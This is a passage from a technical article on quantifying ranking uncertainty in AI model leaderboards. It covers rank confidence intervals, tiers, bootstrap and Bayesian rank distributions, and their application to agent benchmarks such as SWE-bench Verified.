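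D's exact fourth place also depends on how the analyst handles errors of direction. An analyst can correctly conclude that C and D differ but pick the wrong one as better, which would make both ranks wrong. Chetverikov and colleagues therefore require the test procedure to limit the chance of any mistake, whether a false difference or a wrong sign. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini get this protection by testing "better" and "worse" separately, each at half the error rate. With their method, the one-sided p-value for C over D is 0.016, which is above the threshold of 0.0125, so D gets ranks 3 to 4.

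### All pairs at once

Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) construct both marginal and simultaneous intervals in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*. The simultaneous version differs only in that the comparisons between every pair of models on the leaderboard must be correct together. In *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018) explain, with hospitals in mind, that correcting for one institution's comparisons is enough for a reader interested in that institution, but not for a reader of the full ranking.

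Five models make ten pairs. A, B and C each beat E by enough that those three pairs pass easily. A over D (p = 0.0005, threshold 0.0071) and D over E (p = 0.0009, threshold 0.0083) also pass comfortably, while B over D passes narrowly (p = 0.0094, threshold 0.0100). C over D fails (p = 0.031, threshold 0.0125), so the procedure stops with six pairs resolved.

| Model | Overlap rule | Holm, one model at a time | Holm, all ten pairs |
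|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 4 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 1 to 4 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| D | 1 to 5 | 4 | 3 to 4 |
| E | 4 to 5 | 5 | 5 |

The intervals in the last column have the strongest stated guarantee of the three, yet they are narrower than those in the first column because pairing narrows them more than the correction for ten pairs widens them.

Whether B's lead over D is significant depends on the choice of correction. Al Mohamad and colleagues use Tukey's honest significant difference test, which applies one threshold to every pair. For five models, the threshold is 2.73 standard errors of the difference. B leads D by only 2.60, so the test does not separate them, and B gets ranks 1 to 4 while D gets 2 to 4. The all-pairs algorithm of Neuhof and Benjamini, which counts each pair once in each direction, gives the same result. A stepwise version of the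 csranks method first settles the five clearest comparisons. Only pairs among A to D then remain, so the threshold drops to at most 2.57 and the method ranks B above D. Al Mohamad and colleagues considered stepwise versions of Tukey's test but decided against them because nobody had proved that they guard against putting a pair in the wrong order.

Their own intervals are right exactly as often as stated when all the true scores are equal, and more often otherwise. Their proof assumes that the scores are independent. This assumption fits 64 Dutch hospitals with separate patients better than it fits AI models tested on the same tasks. The csranks method accounts for correlations between scores, but its guarantee is approximate and becomes more accurate with more tasks.

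Each model added to a ranking increases the difference needed to separate any two models. Mogstad and colleagues ranked US commuting zones by how far children rise above their parents' position. When they ranked only the 50 most populous zones, the intervals were small, but the ranking became much less informative when they included all zones. Tukey's threshold similarly rises from 2.73 standard errors with five models to about 4.0 with fifty. A's 8-point lead over D is 3.5 standard errors, so it would no longer be resolved on a leaderboard of fifty models, even if nobody used the other 45. A buyer with a shortlist does better to rank only those models, provided the buyer chose them without looking at these results.

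### Unresolved order is not equality

In the all-pairs results, A is better than D, but A and C are unresolved, as are C and D, meaning the data don't settle which model in each pair is better. Unresolved pairs can't all be treated as ties, because if A equaled C and C equaled D, A would equal D. No grouping of the five models into tiers can therefore put every unresolved pair in the same tier and every resolved pair in different tiers. The complete result is a partial order, a list of which models are known to beat which, and tiers simplify it.

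To simplify the results, *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) sorts models into tiers. A model's tier is one more than the length of the longest chain of resolved comparisons above it. No model is resolved as better than A, B or C, so they form the first tier. A is resolved as better than D, which puts D in the second tier, and the chain from A through D to E puts E in the third. Two models in the same tier are never a resolved pair, and a model in tier 3 has a true rank of 3 or worse. The tiers guarantee nothing more, so a first-tier model is not necessarily better than every second-tier model. For example, C is a tier above D, although the data do not settle their order.

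### Which models could be best

Many leaderboard readers only want to know which models might be the best. Al Mohamad and colleagues point out that, with simultaneous rank intervals, these are the models whose intervals start at 1. Here those are A, B and C, while the overlap rule would also include D.

A more direct method, called multiple comparisons with the best, tests only whether some rival beats each model. It skips comparisons lower down the table, so it can use a lower threshold, about 2.16 standard errors for five models instead of 2.73. It keeps the same three models in this example, but a model between roughly 5 and 6 points behind A would drop out under this method and stay in under Tukey's. The resulting set contains the true best model at least 95% of the time. Chetverikov and colleagues extend the idea to the top two, three or more. The set for the top three contains A, B,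 C and D, since D's interval reaches third place.

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a workshop study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applied multiple comparisons with the best to data modelled on six parts of the second Open LLM Leaderboard. When the researchers redrew the tasks, the reported winner was actually the best model between 0% and 58% of the time. Their paired bootstrap version of the test gives a set of models that could be the best. This set included the true best at least 95% of the time, but it held between 8 and 35 models.

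The set sizes matter more to a buyer than the low success rates. If twenty models are within half a point of each other, the reported winner will rarely be the true best but will usually be almost as good. A list of 35 possible winners, however, means that the benchmark cannot guide the choice among them, and the buyer might as well choose by price or speed.

### Agent leaderboards in 2026

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) is the most detailed recent application of these methods. It examines the top ten entries on three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 command-line tasks) and OSWorld-Verified (tasks in ordinary desktop programs).

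Dong and colleagues form tiers by going down the ranking and starting a new tier whenever an agent is significantly worse than the current tier's leader. On the five example models, this produces the same three tiers as the chains above. The winner's curse applies to the leader of each tier, so a test that ignores it will split tiers too readily. In simulations with ten equally good agents, Holm's correction produced a false split 11 to 24% of the time when applied only to the comparisons made while going down the ranking. Dong and colleagues' own procedure tests all pairs together. It sets its threshold by shuffling the agents' names within each task to estimate how large the biggest gap would be by chance. This procedure produced a false split 3 to 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

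| Benchmark | Tiers in the top ten | Resolved pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 | 0 of 45 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1 | 0 of 45 |
| OSWorld-Verified (seven agents with task-level data) | 2 | no neighbouring pair |

The top ten on SWE-bench Verified were easier to rank in September 2024, when they spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. By September 2026, the top ten spanned only 3.6 points and formed a single tier. The single tier is a close call, since 59% of resamples of the tasks gave two tiers. However, resampling adds noise to gaps that are already noisy, so it tends to create splits.

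The test did not separate the current top ten agents, but this is no evidence that they are equally good. The researchers found that it detects a gap of about 6.3 points with 80% power, and it placed ten real entries spaced 5.7 points apart in ten separate tiers, so the method works when the gaps are large. But those top ten agents span only 3.6 points, and the largest gap between neighbours is 1.4, so the test had little chance of separating any of them.

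Grading errors are larger than these gaps. SWE-bench Verified accepts a repair if it passes a set of tests, and some wrong repairs pass. Among the top 30 agents, stricter tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each agent's accepted repairs, with a median of 17.7%. Regrading cut the first tier from 23 agents to five. Among the 18 agents that dropped out, still only 1 of the 153 pairs could be ordered.

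Regrading also reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been exactly level. Deleting the same share of each agent's successes at random reversed about 8 as well, so the reversals are not evidence that bad tests had distorted the order. The order of neighbours was already close to noise, and any disturbance of that size would have reshuffled it. However, the rate of wrongly accepted repairs varied between agents by more than chance, and stricter tests changed which agents belonged to the leading group. These results assume that the stricter tests are correct. Correct repairs that the tests reject could only be simulated, because nobody has published data on them for each agent.

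### How many tasks a gap needs

The number of tasks needed to resolve a pair follows from the paired standard error. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. If both models score about p and their results have correlation r, then

n = 2.80² × 2p(1 − p)(1 − r) / gap²

For A and B, p is 0.73, r is 0.5 and the gap is 0.02, so n = 7.85 × 0.197 / 0.0004, or about 3,900 tasks, as in the earlier table of pairs. Other conditions change the requirement for the same 2-point gap:

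| Comparison | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| One pair chosen in advance, paired | 3,900 |
| The same pair without pairing | 7,700 for each model |
| The same pair, with unlimited runs of each task | 1,900 |
| Any of the ten pairs among five models | 6,600 |
| Any of the 45 pairs among ten models | 8,300 |

The third row assumes, as before, that run noise makes up a quarter of the variance in each score, and so half of the variance in the gap. The last two rows divide the 5% error rate equally among the pairs.

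The same formula shows that SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks, is far too small to separate neighbouring agents in its top ten. For agents that solve 78% of the tasks, again with a correlation of 0.5, resolving the largest gap between neighbours, 1.4 points, would take about 6,900 tasks. Dong and colleagues put the typical gap at 0.2 to 0.4 points, and resolving a gap of 0.3 would take about 150,000 tasks.

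They recommend getting more information from each task instead. ALE-Bench has 40 programming contests in which a better solution earns a higher score, and these scores separate its top ten models into three tiers. When the researchers rescored the same runs as pass or fail against the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and all ten fell into one tier. The finer scores helped because nearly half the runs had beaten the median contestant. On MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions where about a tenth of runs beat the reference, pass-or-fail scoring separated the top ten into four tiers and the finer score separated them into three.

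### Gaps too small to matter

A buyer who would not change a decision over 2 points has no reason to pay for 3,900 tasks to detect them. Neuhof and Benjamini build the indifference margin, δ, into the test itself. To compare models j and k, the analyst tests

H₀: μ_j − μ_k ≤ δ

where μ is a model's true score, and counts j as better only after rejecting this. With δ = 0 it is the ordinary test.

Suppose we set the margin to 2 points for the five models and apply Holm's correction to all ten pairs, testing each direction of a pair at half the error rate. A's lead over D now narrowly fails to exceed 2 points by a convincing amount, and D's lead over E fails too. Only the leads of A, B and C over E pass the test. A, B and C therefore each get ranks 1 to 4, D gets 1 to 5 and E gets 4 to 5. These happen to be the same ranges the overlap rule gave.

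A wide rank interval from this test can mean either that the models are known to be close or that the size of the gap is unknown. The confidence interval for the difference in their scores distinguishes the two cases. For A and B, it runs from −2.4 to 6.4 points, beyond the 2-point margin on both sides, so the data don't establish whether they are within 2 points of each other. If they were exactly equal, it would take about 4,200 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing that they are within that margin, slightly more than it takes to detect a real 2-point gap.

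The analyst has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they can pick one just below the gap that favours one model. Neuhof and Benjamini advise basing the margin on knowledge of the application, or estimating it on one part of the data and testing on the rest.

### Checking while results arrive

All the guarantees so far assume that the evaluator fixes the number of tasks in advance and computes the intervals once. But evaluators often check the standings as results come in, stop when the order seems clear, and add tasks when two models seem close. Each check is another chance to get a wrong interval, and stopping when the intervals look decisive tends to make the final intervals wrong more often.

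Khosravi and Huo measured how repeated checking affects error rates by simulating six models of equal ability on 2,000 tasks. Intervals from Holm's correction over all pairs were wrong in 3 to 4% of runs when computed once. When the intervals were checked 200 times along the way, they were wrong at some point in 30% of runs with one standard paired test and 51% with another. These figures were 5% and 12% when the models differed by 0.4 points.

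Their remedy replaces p-values with a running bet. For each ordered pair of models, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, on every task, bets a fixed fraction of it that the first model will outscore the second. If the first model is not truly better, the bets are fair or losing, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many tasks are run and whenever anyone looks at the results. The method considers every possible ordering of the models. Each ordering implies that certain bets should not make a profit, and the method permanently discards the ordering once the average capital on those bets reaches 20. It reports only what holds in every remaining ordering. With the same six tied models and 200 looks, it was wrong in 1.6% of runs.

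This protection makes models harder to separate when the target is tasks in general. In the five-model example, A beats D on about 59 tasks and loses on 27. Bets on A over D, averaged over the five stake sizes that Khosravi and Huo use, would turn a starting amount of 1 into about 90 after 400 tasks. That would be plenty for one pair chosen in advance. But five models form 20 ordered pairs, and the simplest correction for testing them all raises the required amount to 400. A and D would therefore remain unseparated, although Holm's correction separates them easily when the results are checked only once.

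Separating models takes less data when the target is accuracy on the benchmark's own tasks. Khosravi and Huo replayed stored results from the first Open LLM Leaderboard in random order. Among the twenty highest-scoring models on MMLU, the method had settled half of the pairs by the halfway point and 99% by the end. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it had settled none of the pairs by halfway and 82% by the end. The late increase is partly due to how the target is defined, because near the last task a model's benchmark score is almost fully known, even though its accuracy on other tasks is still uncertain.

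Early stopping can avoid much of the evaluation when the question is narrower. Identifying the top three of all 395 leaderboard models on MMLU took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were clearly outside the top three and their evaluation could stop early. When only the twenty best models were compared, it took 31%.

### Predicting a rank on new material

A model's average rank over many subjects may not describe its rank in any one of them well. In 27 of the 57 MMLU subjects, Neuhof and Benjamini found that at least 14 of the 15 models could have been among the top three. A user with a new kind of work may therefore want a range for the model's rank on a new subject instead of its rank on the average.

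Neuhof and Benjamini obtain one in two stages, using conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn past cases into a range for the next one. First they compute a Holm rank interval for the model in every subject. Then they sort the lower ends of these intervals and, separately, the upper ends, and cut off a share of the extremes. With N subjects and an allowed error rate α for this second stage, the prediction interval runs from the lower end in position

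k_l = (N + 1) × α/2, rounded down

to the upper end in position

k_u = (N + 1) × (1 − α/2), rounded up.

If the next subject is drawn from the same population as the others, its interval is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list, so the cut-offs limit how often it falls outside them. The total error rate is at most α plus the error rate of the first-stage intervals.

For MMLU, they built the intervals from 47 subjects and kept 10 for testing. They set α to 0.5, so the interval ran from the 12th-lowest lower end to the 36th-lowest upper end. They allowed another 5% for the first stage, which left a guaranteed coverage of only 45%. On the ten held-out subjects, the observed coverage was at least 45% for every model. A buyer would usually want coverage nearer 90%. With 47 subjects and 5% allowed at each stage, the interval would run from the lowest lower end to the highest upper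 end, so one odd subject at each extreme would determine it.

Adding tasks to each subject narrows the first-stage intervals, but adding subjects does not narrow the prediction intervals, because a model's true rank varies from one subject to the next. In simulations with 10 models and 200 observations per dataset, increasing the number of datasets from 20 to 60 left the average width of the prediction intervals almost unchanged, at about a fifth of the possible range.

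Rank intervals can lead to a different conclusion than average ratings. TabArena uses 51 datasets to rate 44 methods for making predictions from tables of data. One version of the nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar past cases, has a higher rating than five other methods, but its rank intervals are consistently among the worst, as are those of the other versions. Two of the leading methods, RealMLP and CatBoost, have identical prediction intervals. However, RealMLP has narrower rank intervals on datasets where the answer is a number, and CatBoost has narrower ones where the answer is one of several categories. Someone who knows which kind of data they will be working with can use the intervals for that kind alone.

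## Rank distributions from resampling

A rank distribution gives the likelihood of each position a model could hold, which a rank interval leaves out. Each likelihood is the share of simulated leaderboards in which the model takes that position. Evaluators usually simulate these leaderboards with the bootstrap, which treats the benchmark's tasks as a stand-in for the wider pool of possible tasks and draws new samples from them.

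### Resampling the five-model leaderboard

The evaluator arranges the results in a grid with one row per task and one column per model, then follows four steps:

1. Draw 400 rows at random with replacement. Some tasks appear more than once, and about 37% do not appear at all.
2. Average each column to get a new score for every model.
3. Sort the models by these scores and record each one's position. Models that tie share the positions between them.
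4. Repeat several thousand times and turn the counts into shares.

Drawing whole rows keeps the models paired. If the evaluator drew separate tasks for each model, B would outscore A in about 26% of resamples instead of 18%. When Zhou and colleagues resampled whole problems this way, the 95% rank intervals covered two to four positions for 15 of their 16 models.

For models A to E, a normal approximation gives these shares, in per cent:

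| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77 | 19 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 17 | 52 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 29 | 63 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 | 98 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Holm's correction gave A and B the same rank interval, 1 to 3, but A ranks first in more than four times as many resamples as B.

### Why near-ties mislead the bootstrap

The 77% is too high an estimate of the chance that A would lead again on 400 new tasks, because the resamples are centred on A's observed lead, and part of that lead may be luck.

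Resampling can strongly favor one of two equally good models. Each would win half the time on new tasks, but in the existing data one will be ahead by chance, and it will stay ahead in most resamples. A model that leads by z standard errors wins a share Φ(z) of the resamples, where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below z, so a lead of one standard error gives it 84%. Because z follows the same distribution across benchmarks when the models are equally good, a given model's share is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 100%. On one benchmark in ten, one of the two models will therefore win more than 95% of the resamples. Adding tasks does not help, because the chance lead and its standard error shrink together.

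Hall and Miller (2009) proved in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* that this failure is general. In one of their examples, five competitors have the same true score, but one has an observed score that is one standard error too high. Its average rank over the resamples is 1.95 instead of 3, and its rank varies too little. With enough data, the bootstrap identifies which ranks are possible for a competitor but misestimates how often each occurs, so an interval that cuts off the rarer ranks can exclude the true one.

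This probably explains why the bootstrap intervals in Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations lost so much coverage when models were tied. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* advises against bootstrap methods for inference on ranks altogether, because the institutions people want to compare tend to differ very little.

### Drawing fewer tasks

A partial repair is to draw m tasks in each resample, with m smaller than the number of tasks N. The observed lead stays the same, but the noise around it grows by a factor of √(N/m), so the leader's share of wins becomes

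share = Φ( z × √(m/N) )

As m/N falls, the share for two equal models approaches 50%, as it should. Real gaps remain clear if m is still large in absolute terms. In theory, m should therefore be large but only a small fraction of N.

Hall and Miller applied this to a ranking of 75 secondary schools in New South Wales. With the ordinary bootstrap, the 95% intervals averaged more than 14 places wide. Drawing 35.5% of each school's exam results, a fraction they tuned to the data, made the intervals 58% wider on average. The widest covered 81% of the possible positions.

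The repair gives the right shares when every gap between models is either much smaller than the noise in the full data or much larger than the noise in the smaller resamples. The shares can still be wrong when gaps fall between those extremes, as many do on a crowded leaderboard.

In the five-model example, drawing 219 of the 400 tasks lowers A's share of first places from 77% to 67%, and raises B's to 22% and C's to 11%. The lower figure for A is more realistic because A's observed lead contains noise, and so will the scores on 400 new tasks. If nothing else is known about A and B, allowing for both sources of noise gives A about a 74% chance of outscoring B again, compared with 82% from the ordinary bootstrap. Drawing exactly half the tasks also gives 74%.

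### RULER

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) bases a leaderboard report on this method, called RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report). Each resample draws N^0.9 tasks, rounded down, from a benchmark of N, which is 268 for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. RULER uses the same 5,000 resamples to correct for the winner's curse and to produce a table of rank shares and a set of tiers.

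The correction for position k is

adjustment = √(m/N) × average of (score in the resample − score on all tasks)

where the average runs over whichever model takes position k in each resample. A model that comes first on 268 tasks has usually had some luck, so its score there tends to exceed its score on all 500. The average excess measures how much luck it takes to win with 268 tasks. Multiplying by √(268/500), or 0.73, scales it down to the smaller amount of luck in a 500-task leaderboard. For the five-model example, the adjustment for first place is about 1.0 point, which lowers A's score from 74 to 73%. The adjustment depends on the position, so any model that finished first among these results would lose the same amount.

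Xu and colleagues call the table of shares a rank probability matrix. To get an 80% rank interval from it, they start at the best position and add up a model's shares. The interval begins where the running total reaches 10% and ends where it reaches 90%. The intervals are 1 to 2 for A, 1 to 3 for B and C, 4 for D, and 5 for E.

The tiers are built from the top of the leaderboard down. A model joins the current tier if its interval and those of all the tier's members share at least one position. Otherwise it starts a new tier. A, B and C form the first tier because their intervals all include positions 1 and 2, and D and E each get a tier of their own.

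### How firmly real leaders lead

Xu and colleagues analyzed a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 entries, each a model with its scaffold. Two entries tied for first at 79.2%, and the adjustment lowered both to 78.3%. They took 30.5% and 29.0% of the first places in the resamples, while the third entry, which had solved two fewer tasks, took 26.4%. The leaders' 80% intervals ran from rank 1 to rank 6, and 13 entries shared the top tier.

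The record on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Xu and colleagues note that seven of these rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. That comparison may make the records look weaker than they are, because the previous record-holder's score was also inflated, and some of the inflation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A paired comparison between the old and new leaders would be a better test of a new record.

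The same analysis covered 14 benchmarks from five families. The winner's adjustment exceeded one point on seven of them, and 12 had more than one model in the top tier. A selection shows the range:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 |
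| Tau2-Bench Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

The two benchmarks with only 50 tasks have the largest adjustments. If the leading models are close to equal, the winner's inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, as a standard error does. By this rule, Xu and colleagues estimate that a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to bring the expected inflation down to half a point. A small inflation does not guarantee a clear winner, however. WildBench's leader loses only a tenth of a point, but it still shares its tier. (The WildBench snapshot is also from August 2024, so its leaders are long out of date.)

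Resampling doesn't measure whether the tasks are any good. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, reports that OpenAI declared in February that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value as a benchmark. Models had seen some of its problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Resampling reproduces these faults in every simulated leaderboard, so the 30% shares describe which entry would win on more tasks of the same kind, graded the same way.

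### Testing the adjustment

To check the adjustment on real data, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, 200 times. They ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. The winner's luck on the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so the drop in its score measures the winner's curse. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the size of this error was 2.38 points before adjustment and 0.73 after. Both errors are larger than on the full leaderboards because each half has fewer tasks.

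The average hides some failures. The adjustment cut the winner's error from 1.96 points to 0.18 on SWE-bench Verified, but on LiveBench's instruction-following tasks it left 3.2 of the original 7.8 points. On the pooled LiveBench tasks, the winner's score was only 0.2 points too high before the adjustment and 0.6 points too low after it.

They also simulated 100 leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, in which the true scores were known:

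| Correction | Average error of the winner's score | Typical size of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| Fewer-than-N bootstrap | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| Splitting the tasks in half | +0.06 | 1.64 |
| Empirical Bayes | +1.10 | 1.75 |

The last column is the root mean squared error, which includes random error as well as systematic overstatement. The adjustment removes about 85% of the overstatement but only about a fifth of the typical error, since there is no way to know whether a particular winner was lucky. The ordinary bootstrap does almost as well here, despite its trouble with near-ties. Empirical Bayes pulls each score towards the average of all the models, by an amount that depends on the spread of the leaderboard. It probably does badly because the 173 scores are spread over a wide range, so it pulls them very little, even though the leaders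 are tightly bunched.

Both checks concern the adjusted scores. Neither tests how often the rank intervals contain the true ranks.

### What the intervals and tiers depend on

Xu and colleagues prove that their tiers are correct in the long run if the models fall into groups with exactly equal true scores and clear gaps between the groups, an assumption they describe as a deliberate idealization. They also state that their intervals summarize the resampled ranks and do not provide simultaneous coverage. An 80% interval here contains 80% of a model's ranks in the resamples, but it is not guaranteed to contain the model's true rank 80% of the time.

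The top tier becomes much larger as the intervals retain a larger share of the resampled positions. On SWE-bench Verified, it grows from 13 entries at 80% to 15 at 90%, 24 at 95% and 29 at 99%. The 95% figure is close to the 23 agents that Dong and colleagues placed in the first tier of the same benchmark using an all-pairs test. In the five-model example, retaining 95% widens the intervals to 1–3 for A, 1–4 for C and 3–4 for D. Holm's correction over all ten pairs gave the same intervals, but the bootstrap does not guarantee them.

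The number of tasks per resample also requires judgment, since no general theory gives the best value. In a simulation with two models and 500 tasks, when the models truly differed by half a point, the worse one won 43% of the time, and the winner's score was 1.23 points too high on average. Drawing 268 tasks per resample reduced that error to 0.22 points. When the models differed by 10 points, the winner's curse was negligible, but the method still subtracted 0.18 points. Drawing only 41 tasks increased this overcorrection to about 0.8 points and lowered the better model's share of first places from 97% to 81%.

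Xu and colleagues tried exponents from 0.4 to 0.9 on the 14 real benchmarks, and their default of 0.9 gave the smallest winner's adjustment on every one. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment rose from 1.1 points at the default to 1.9 with 12 tasks per resample. (The published figure of 0.9 points is lower because the two tied leaders each receive the average of the first- and second-place adjustments.) On the pooled LiveBench tasks, the adjustment rose from 0.1 to 2.6 points, but the leader is well ahead, so the larger values are probably overcorrections.

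The method also treats tasks as independent, although the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 code repositories. In a stress test, Xu and colleagues let all the tasks from a repository rise or fall together. The winner's adjustment hardly changed, so adjusted scores look fairly robust on SWE-bench. The membership of the top tier does not look robust, since the tier fell from 13 entries to four. The smaller tier is not evidence that grouping tasks by repository makes the ranking more certain, because the test also dropped the smaller resamples, which alone would narrow the intervals, and 12 repositories are too few to estimate shared effects well. On the telecom tasks, treating three types of issue as clusters lowered the leader's share of first places from 94% to 76%.

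### Rank distributions from a Bayesian model

Bayesian analysis can also produce rank distributions. The analyst combines a prior for the true scores with the results to get a posterior distribution. Software then draws thousands of possible sets of true scores from the posterior and ranks the models within each set. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis*, a medical guide, gives the example of a treatment that ranks first in 5,000 of 10,000 draws, second in 4,000 and third in 1,000, so its chances of holding those ranks are 50%, 40% and 10%.

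These numbers are the probabilities that a model's true score ranks in each position, given the prior and the data, whereas the bootstrap shares estimate how positions would vary over new sets of tasks. If the prior is nearly flat and the analysis keeps the models paired, the two sets of numbers are nearly equal, so A's posterior chance of being best would also be about 77%. A flat prior treats large gaps between models as no less plausible than small ones, so it does not protect against reading too much into a lucky lead.

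A hierarchical prior offers some, because it applies partial pooling to the models' scores:

estimate = w × observed score + (1 − w) × group average, with w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the spread of the true scores. Luettgau and colleagues argue that hierarchical models need no separate correction for multiple comparisons because they estimate everything at once. That is reasonable if the prior describes the models well, but a single bell curve fitted to 173 widely spread entries gives little information about the few at the top. Empirical Bayes had the same weakness in the simulation above.

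*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2025) compares bootstrap and Bayesian intervals on a constructed example. Two models answer three sets of questions, and each set counts equally towards their average scores. On the first set, which has 200 questions, they get 100 and 115 right. On the other two, with 10,000 and 20,000 questions, both get exactly half right. The second model is truly better on the first set by 2.5 points. The 95% bootstrap interval for its lead in average score runs from −1.0 to 5.9 points, which includes zero. The Bayesian interval runs from 0.3 to 2.1 points, entirely above zero, and so correctly indicates that the second model is better.

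That result came mostly from the prior, which carried as much weight as about 4,000 questions per set for each model and put the second model's accuracy at 52.5% and the first's at 50%. Swapping the two priors would reverse the conclusion from the same answers, with an interval that excludes zero in the first model's favour. An informative prior can compensate for a small dataset when it is right, but a leaderboard operator would struggle to defend one that favours a particular company's model.

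Even a posterior probability near 100% applies only to the conditions of the test. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of making a neural network estimate its own uncertainty, training each on 50 random training sets of each size. On data about the energy efficiency of buildings, Monte Carlo dropout had a 100% chance of beating deep ensembles with 50 training examples, but a 2% chance with 200. Both results may well be right, since one method may suit small training sets and the other larger ones. A rank distribution computed at one size therefore can't show whether the order will reverse at another.

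*Don't Pass@k* (2025) shows that ranking close models reliably can take many trials. It simulates eleven models with known success rates and ranks them by posterior averages. This ranking put two close neighbours in the right order 83.7% of the time with 80 trials and 96.9% with 285. Two other models had identical success rates, but ranking by averages still separated them. Ranking with 95% intervals left the close neighbours undecided.

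### Chance of being first and expected rank

Sorting a table of rank shares by each model's chance of being first produces a single order, but it can favour a model simply because nobody has tested it much.

Suppose a sixth model, F, has attempted only 40 tasks and solved 28 of them. Its score is 70%, below A, B and C, with a standard error of 7.2 points. Treating its errors as independent of the others' and using a flat prior gives:

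| Model | Tasks | Score | Chance of being first | Expected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 74% | 56% | 1.6 |
| B | 400 | 72% | 12% | 2.5 |
| C | 400 | 71% | 4% | 3.0 |
| F | 40 | 70% | 28% | 3.2 |
| D | 400 | 66% | 0% | 4.7 |
| E | 400 | 58% | 0% | 5.9 |

F has more than twice B's chance of being first, although it scored lower. F's error is wide enough that its true score could be 78%, which B's results all but rule out. F's true score could just as easily be 62%, and F has about a 30% chance of being worse than D. The chance of being first takes into account how high F's true score might be, but not how low.

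The expected rank counts both halves. It is the average position over all the draws, and it can be computed from pairs:

expected rank of X = 1 + the sum, over all other models, of the chance that each is better than X

By this measure F comes fourth, in line with its score. If F had solved 30 of its 40 tasks, its score of 75% would be the highest, and it would have a better than even chance of being first. But its expected rank would be 2.2, behind A's 1.8, because 40 tasks are weak evidence that F is better than any other model.

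Medical statisticians have faced this problem when ranking drugs. *Ranking treatments in frequentist network meta-analysis works without resampling methods* (Rücker and Schwarzer, 2015) analyses 26 trials of ten diabetes treatments. Pioglitazone and metformin have almost the same estimated effect, but the estimate for metformin is more precise. Pioglitazone is more likely to be the best treatment (23% to 15%), while metformin is more likely to be among the best three (67% to 64%) and has a slightly better expected rank. *Graphical Tools for Network Meta-Analysis in STATA* recommends against ranking by the chance of being best alone, because it can favour treatments with little evidence. In an example from *Multivariate and network meta-analysis of multiple outcomes and multiple treatments*, one clot-dissolving drug has a 51.7% chance of being the most effective, more than twice that of the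 runner-up, although its advantage is probably too small to matter to patients.

Medical papers usually report the expected rank on a scale from 0 to 1, under the name SUCRA:

SUCRA = (n − expected rank) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of competitors. A treatment that always ranks first scores 1. Rücker and Schwarzer show that averaging one-sided p-values over all of a treatment's rivals gives nearly the same number without any resampling. They also conclude that neither measure has a major advantage over looking at the estimates with their intervals. The order it produces is mostly the order of the plain scores, with changes only where two scores are close and one is much less certain.

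Expected rank also distorts rankings, because weak evidence pulls an AI model towards the middle of the table. A strong newcomer can therefore rank too low and a poor one too high. If the statistical model is right, sorting by expected rank minimizes the average squared error in the ranks, but the result still depends on how the analyst fits that model. Henderson (2025), in *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking*, chose the parameters to minimize an estimate of the ranking error itself, which produced more accurate rankings in simulations than ordinary expected ranks did.

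Expected rank, or simply the scores and their intervals, deserves more weight when choosing a model today. The chance of being first is more useful for deciding which model to test further, and F's 28% makes it the best candidate for another few hundred tasks. A hierarchical prior would narrow the disagreement between the two measures by pulling F's score towards the others, which would cut F's chance of being first to under 20%.

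## Fuzzy ranking indices

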